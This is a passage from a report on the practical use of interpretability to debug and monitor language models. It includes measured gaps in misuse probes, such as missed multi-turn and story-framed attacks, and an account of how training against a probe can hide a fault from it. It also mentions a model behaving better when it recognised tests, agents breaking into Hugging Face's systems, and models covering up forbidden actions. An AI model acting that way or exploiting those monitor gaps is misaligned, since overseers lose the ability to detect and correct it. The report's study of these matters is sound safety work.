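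*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the best layer to edit is the one where the investigation found the cause, using factual knowledge as the test case. The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a landmark, so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. It then restores the original activations at one place at a time. The tracing effect at each place measures how much the restoration brings back the right answer. The researchers then edited facts at various layers and checked whether the tracing effect predicted how well each edit worked.

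Tracing effects barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. Across all the editing methods and tasks, they explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer alone explained. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the span that tracing had restored, made little difference. The link was strongest in a task that gave the edited model the same noisy input as tracing does, but even there tracing explained only an additional 3%.

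One likely reason is that tracing shows where information passes through the model's original computation, but an edit only has to change the answer and may be able to do so at another layer. The engineer might trace "non-native speaker" to layer 12 and find that the best edit is at layer 20, where the model starts to favour Russian words.

Attribution can still help with repair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing changed misbehaviour by steering with the latents they had scored, and Yona and colleagues stopped a fault by patching the neurons they had identified. Attribution can produce a shortlist of repairs to try, but the engineer should also test other layers and other kinds of change.

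AxBench found a similar gap between detecting a concept and steering a model toward it. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents by their detection scores greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

Similar-looking features can also have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was involved in writing colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature made Claude give the code for blue.

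The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. They scored the position of the correct feature from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random ranking would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. This small, preliminary test suggests that an engineer who picks a feature by its label will often suppress the wrong one.

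### Leaving the model alone and monitoring it

A probe can read activations that the model already computes, so monitoring adds little computation. Software such as *Undercurrent* (2026) lets a probe stop a reply in progress or record a warning.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same prompts. The results come from tests, not live traffic.

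| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

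The probe used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model, but its performance depended heavily on its design. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts, probably because the harmless text diluted the signal.

When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. Suppose a million short prompts include 100 attacks. At the rates in the table, the probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 1.3% of its warnings would be correct. Developers therefore often use a probe to decide which prompts to send to a monitor that needs more compute. When Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, though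 the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic has built a similar system for Claude to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It used about one-fortieth of the compute of a classifier that read everything, and it adds about 1% to Claude's running cost, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The 0.05% covers all flagged traffic and doesn't measure how many attacks got through. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

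Newer probes can be more accurate than a language model that reads the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained for Reflection AI's model Beam. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in conversations with AI agents, while a monitor based on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%, but it needed an additional GPU. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Live attackers could have adapted to the probe, so that result may be optimistic.

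OpenAI also uses activation probes, as the first layer of the system that monitors its internal traffic. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the later layers include a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and a human response.

None of these monitors repairs the model. If the support assistant writes 100 of its 10,000 replies in Russian and a probe catches 93 of them, seven still reach customers. For the other 93, the shop has to delay the reply, generate a new one or hand the customer to a person. An update may also change how the model represents the fault, so the shop would have to retest the probe after each one.

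However, monitoring can start before anyone understands the cause, and the conversations it flags give engineers more failures to study. It may also catch problems that leave no trace in the model's writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers catching such problems increasingly urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

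### Training against the warning signal

Once a probe detects a fault, a developer may want to use its score as a penalty in training. This could remove the fault, but it could also teach the model to represent the same information in a way the probe doesn't detect.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the probe's score is the first. Before a Russian reply, the activation is (3, 0), so the score is 3. Training could change the activation to (0, 3) and adjust later layers to use the second number instead. The score would then fall to zero, and the penalty would fall as much as it would after a real repair, but the assistant would still answer in Russian.

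A low score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the fault has gone. The developer may also have lost the signal they would have used to detect its return. This matters most for faults that are hard to see in the output, such as unwritten reasoning about how to mislead a grader, because there may be no other reliable way to check for them.

Training on an internal signal can still work when the fault is easy to measure in the model's outputs, as with Deng and colleagues' penalty on the signal for Chinese. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether developers should use their probe's scores for optimisation. A more cautious approach is to use the signal to find faulty training examples, then correct them without adding the probe to the training objective. Developers who do train against a probe can train a new one on the repaired model's activations to help check whether the information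 has only moved.

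## What keeps teams from adopting it?

Probes, steering and attribution all require access to a model's activations. Companies that rent a model usually don't have this access, because the developer's interface only takes in text and returns text. AI labs can inspect every activation in their own models, so they have other reasons for holding back.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

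Surveys of practitioners give only indirect evidence, because they usually ask about testing or explanation in general. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 people about explainability, only nine of whom worked in industry. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant, as it interviewed 19 people who work on language-model products, in organisations ranging from tiny startups to large corporations. Most used models through an interface, though some had experimented with fine-tuning small local ones. The study deliberately chose people who build on existing models, so the interviews show what such teams struggle with, but not how common such teams are.

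Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning test results into improvements. One team scored its assistant's answers for groundedness, meaning whether the source documents supported them, but its developers couldn't say what they would do about a score of 0.5. Another interviewee had so many settings to adjust that the problem became "Which dials do I change?" A third sometimes found it easier to start again.

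Many possible causes of a wrong answer are outside the language model. Suppose a shop's support assistant tells a customer that a parcel is in Leipzig when it is in Lyon. The search step may have fetched the wrong tracking record, the record may be out of date, or the model may have misread it. In the first two cases, attribution would correctly show that the model copied "Leipzig" from the text it received, but an engineer who had logged that text would see the same thing in a minute.

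Many teams also lack the tests they need before investigating a model's internals. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft, with 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. If the shop can't reliably count Russian replies, it can't tell whether suppressing a feature reduced them. Even teams that find a fault may not fix it. One interviewee described teams that learned of problems late in development and released the product anyway.

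Lack of access to model internals is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of interest in explanations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners now regularly use explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, and increasingly customise them. These tools estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction by varying the input and recording how the output changes. They work on any model because they don't need access to its internals. A customer of a closed model could similarly vary the words of a prompt, but that would be prompt-level debugging rather than mechanistic attribution.

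A company can access activations by running an open-weight model itself, but it needs suitable hardware. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees said that no municipality's current hardware could run large language models.

### Software built to serve replies

Even a company that runs its own model doesn't get activations by default. Serving engines such as vLLM discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Keeping them all takes a lot of memory. In a 60-layer model with 8,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, saving one activation from each layer takes 960,000 bytes per token, or 9.6 GB for a 10,000-token conversation. Saving a single layer would take only 160 MB, but the engineer would have to know which layer to save.

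Latent attribution also needs gradients, but serving engines normally run only forward passes. The engineer therefore has to replay the failed conversation in research software, using the exact tokens and the same weights.

This obstacle is easier to remove than the others. Software such as *Undercurrent* already connects probes to running models, and the probe for Reflection AI's Beam barely slowed the model down. Both are for monitoring, whereas attribution can run later on a handful of saved failures and doesn't have to keep up with live traffic.

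Maintenance is a longer-lasting burden. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector can stop working without raising an error, and a monitor can miss a concept when users phrase it in an unfamiliar way. They advise developers to keep measuring these tools on live data and to have a conservative fallback for when they fail.

### Obstacles inside AI labs

Labs have the weights, but they have to train each natural language autoencoder (NLA) or sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a particular model. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider the method intractable for frontier models. That may be too pessimistic for large labs, since Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Retraining for every release is harder to justify. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in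 about half a year, so a tool that took two months to train and label could soon be out of date. Reusing tools across versions, as Anthropic does with NLAs, would reduce the problem.

Sometimes the model is no longer available. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that outside investigators could not query the main model afterwards.

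#### Too few specialists

Anthropic's researchers concede that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Someone has to interpret them, and few people can. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That is still too few to staff the product teams of every company that uses language models.

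Teams need to know the tools, but they also need experience in ruling out the many other explanations for a model's behaviour, as Nanda stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind sees little difference between planning a careful activation-patching experiment and choosing the right edits to a prompt. A lab with one experienced specialist may therefore get more from that person's prompt experiments than from a new feature dictionary.

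#### Simpler methods often work

Even when a problem requires access to activations, a very simple method may be enough. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing being tested from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind notes that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. The intervention improved the test without fixing the model, but it didn't require a dictionary or an attribution graph.

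Barez and colleagues make similar recommendations in their guide to choosing methods. For auditing a model, they list behavioural tests, probes and automated audits by language models. They reserve circuit discovery for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation.

#### No accepted measure of time saved

A manager deciding whether to hire an interpretability specialist would want to know how many days of debugging the hire would save, but none of the published cases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba or Goodfire gives that figure. CHIVE and *AuditBench* compare accuracy with and without internal tools, but not the time a person takes to repair a real fault.

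Researchers use measures that suit each method. Barez and colleagues observe that studies of SAEs report reconstruction or sparsity, while studies of circuit discovery report coverage, faithfulness or efficiency. A better score on any of these might not shorten an investigation.

It is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third found in 2025 that both teams' accounts were incomplete. A product team can stop before its explanation is complete if a repair works, but it then has to show that the explanation led to the repair.

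A lab could measure the benefit directly by assigning incoming faults at random to engineers with and without internal tools, then recording how many hours each group took to confirm a cause. The same records would show how often the tools misled engineers.

### How the labs changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It made them reconstruct activations more accurately, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team learned more from trying them on practical tasks. Nanda reports that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

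In December 2025, the team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers now choose a problem that matters for safety, then a measurable task that stands in for it, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try the simplest methods first. In exploratory projects, they work for about two weeks before looking for a task to validate their findings.

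Google DeepMind gives several technical reasons for shifting its focus away from full reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still leave substantial errors, models can compensate for a disabled component, and the computation is much more complicated in agents that use tools over many turns. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one of several approaches that might work.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that demanding a path to impact steers researchers away from curiosity-driven discoveries, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have described such a path in advance. Another reader, who had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome had been foreseeable.

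*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers compare internal methods with outside methods that lack their extra overhead. As a result, work survives by winning that comparison rather than by producing understanding. The comparison is fair for a team repairing a product, because the team has to deal with the overhead, but less fair for a lab preparing for models whose outputs reveal less than they do today.

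That prospect is one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its own research focus. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

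Lindsey expects monitoring based on outputs and written reasoning to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking internally. The announcement cites Anthropic's results on Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second reason is the growing number of incidents, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find the causes and explain them to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which part of its context influenced it. Tools that examine a model's internals are suited to these questions, but Anthropic got most of its answers about the break-ins by testing the model from the outside, so the need for these tools is clearer than their ability to meet it.

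Lindsey is also cautious about reliability. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to support its production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools dependable enough to be the main line of defence.

### Signs that adoption is growing

Open tools have removed much of the set-up for people who use open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with finished NLAs. In October 2026, Anthropic published code for the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, along with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. An earlier version averaged measurements from many token positions equally, so noisy positions spoiled the result. The new version groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,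 2026) organises the field's methods into a practical sequence from diagnosis to intervention. These resources make debugging easier to attempt, but their availability doesn't show that any product team has repaired anything with them.

AI agents could ease the shortage of specialists, but automating an investigation doesn't make its tools more informative. Barez and colleagues describe how an agent might investigate a hidden gender bias by training a probe for gender, turning the probe into a steering direction and testing whether the model uses that direction. This would be debugging, but the example is hypothetical. CHIVE found that reading activations gave agents no clear advantage.

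Investors expect commercial demand. Goodfire, founded in 2024, raised $150 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to AI Engineer's *Goodfire*. The company sells its Silico agent partly for debugging unexpected predictions, but its work for Rakuten is monitoring, and some of its other projects involve scientific models. With the Mayo Clinic, for example, it used a genomics model to produce predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants. The funding is therefore weak evidence of how many companies debug language models this way.

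Banks are another possible market, because they have to manage the risks of the models they use. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. This shows that a regulated company outside the AI industry is interested in using interpretability for monitoring, but not for tracing a fault to its cause and repairing it.
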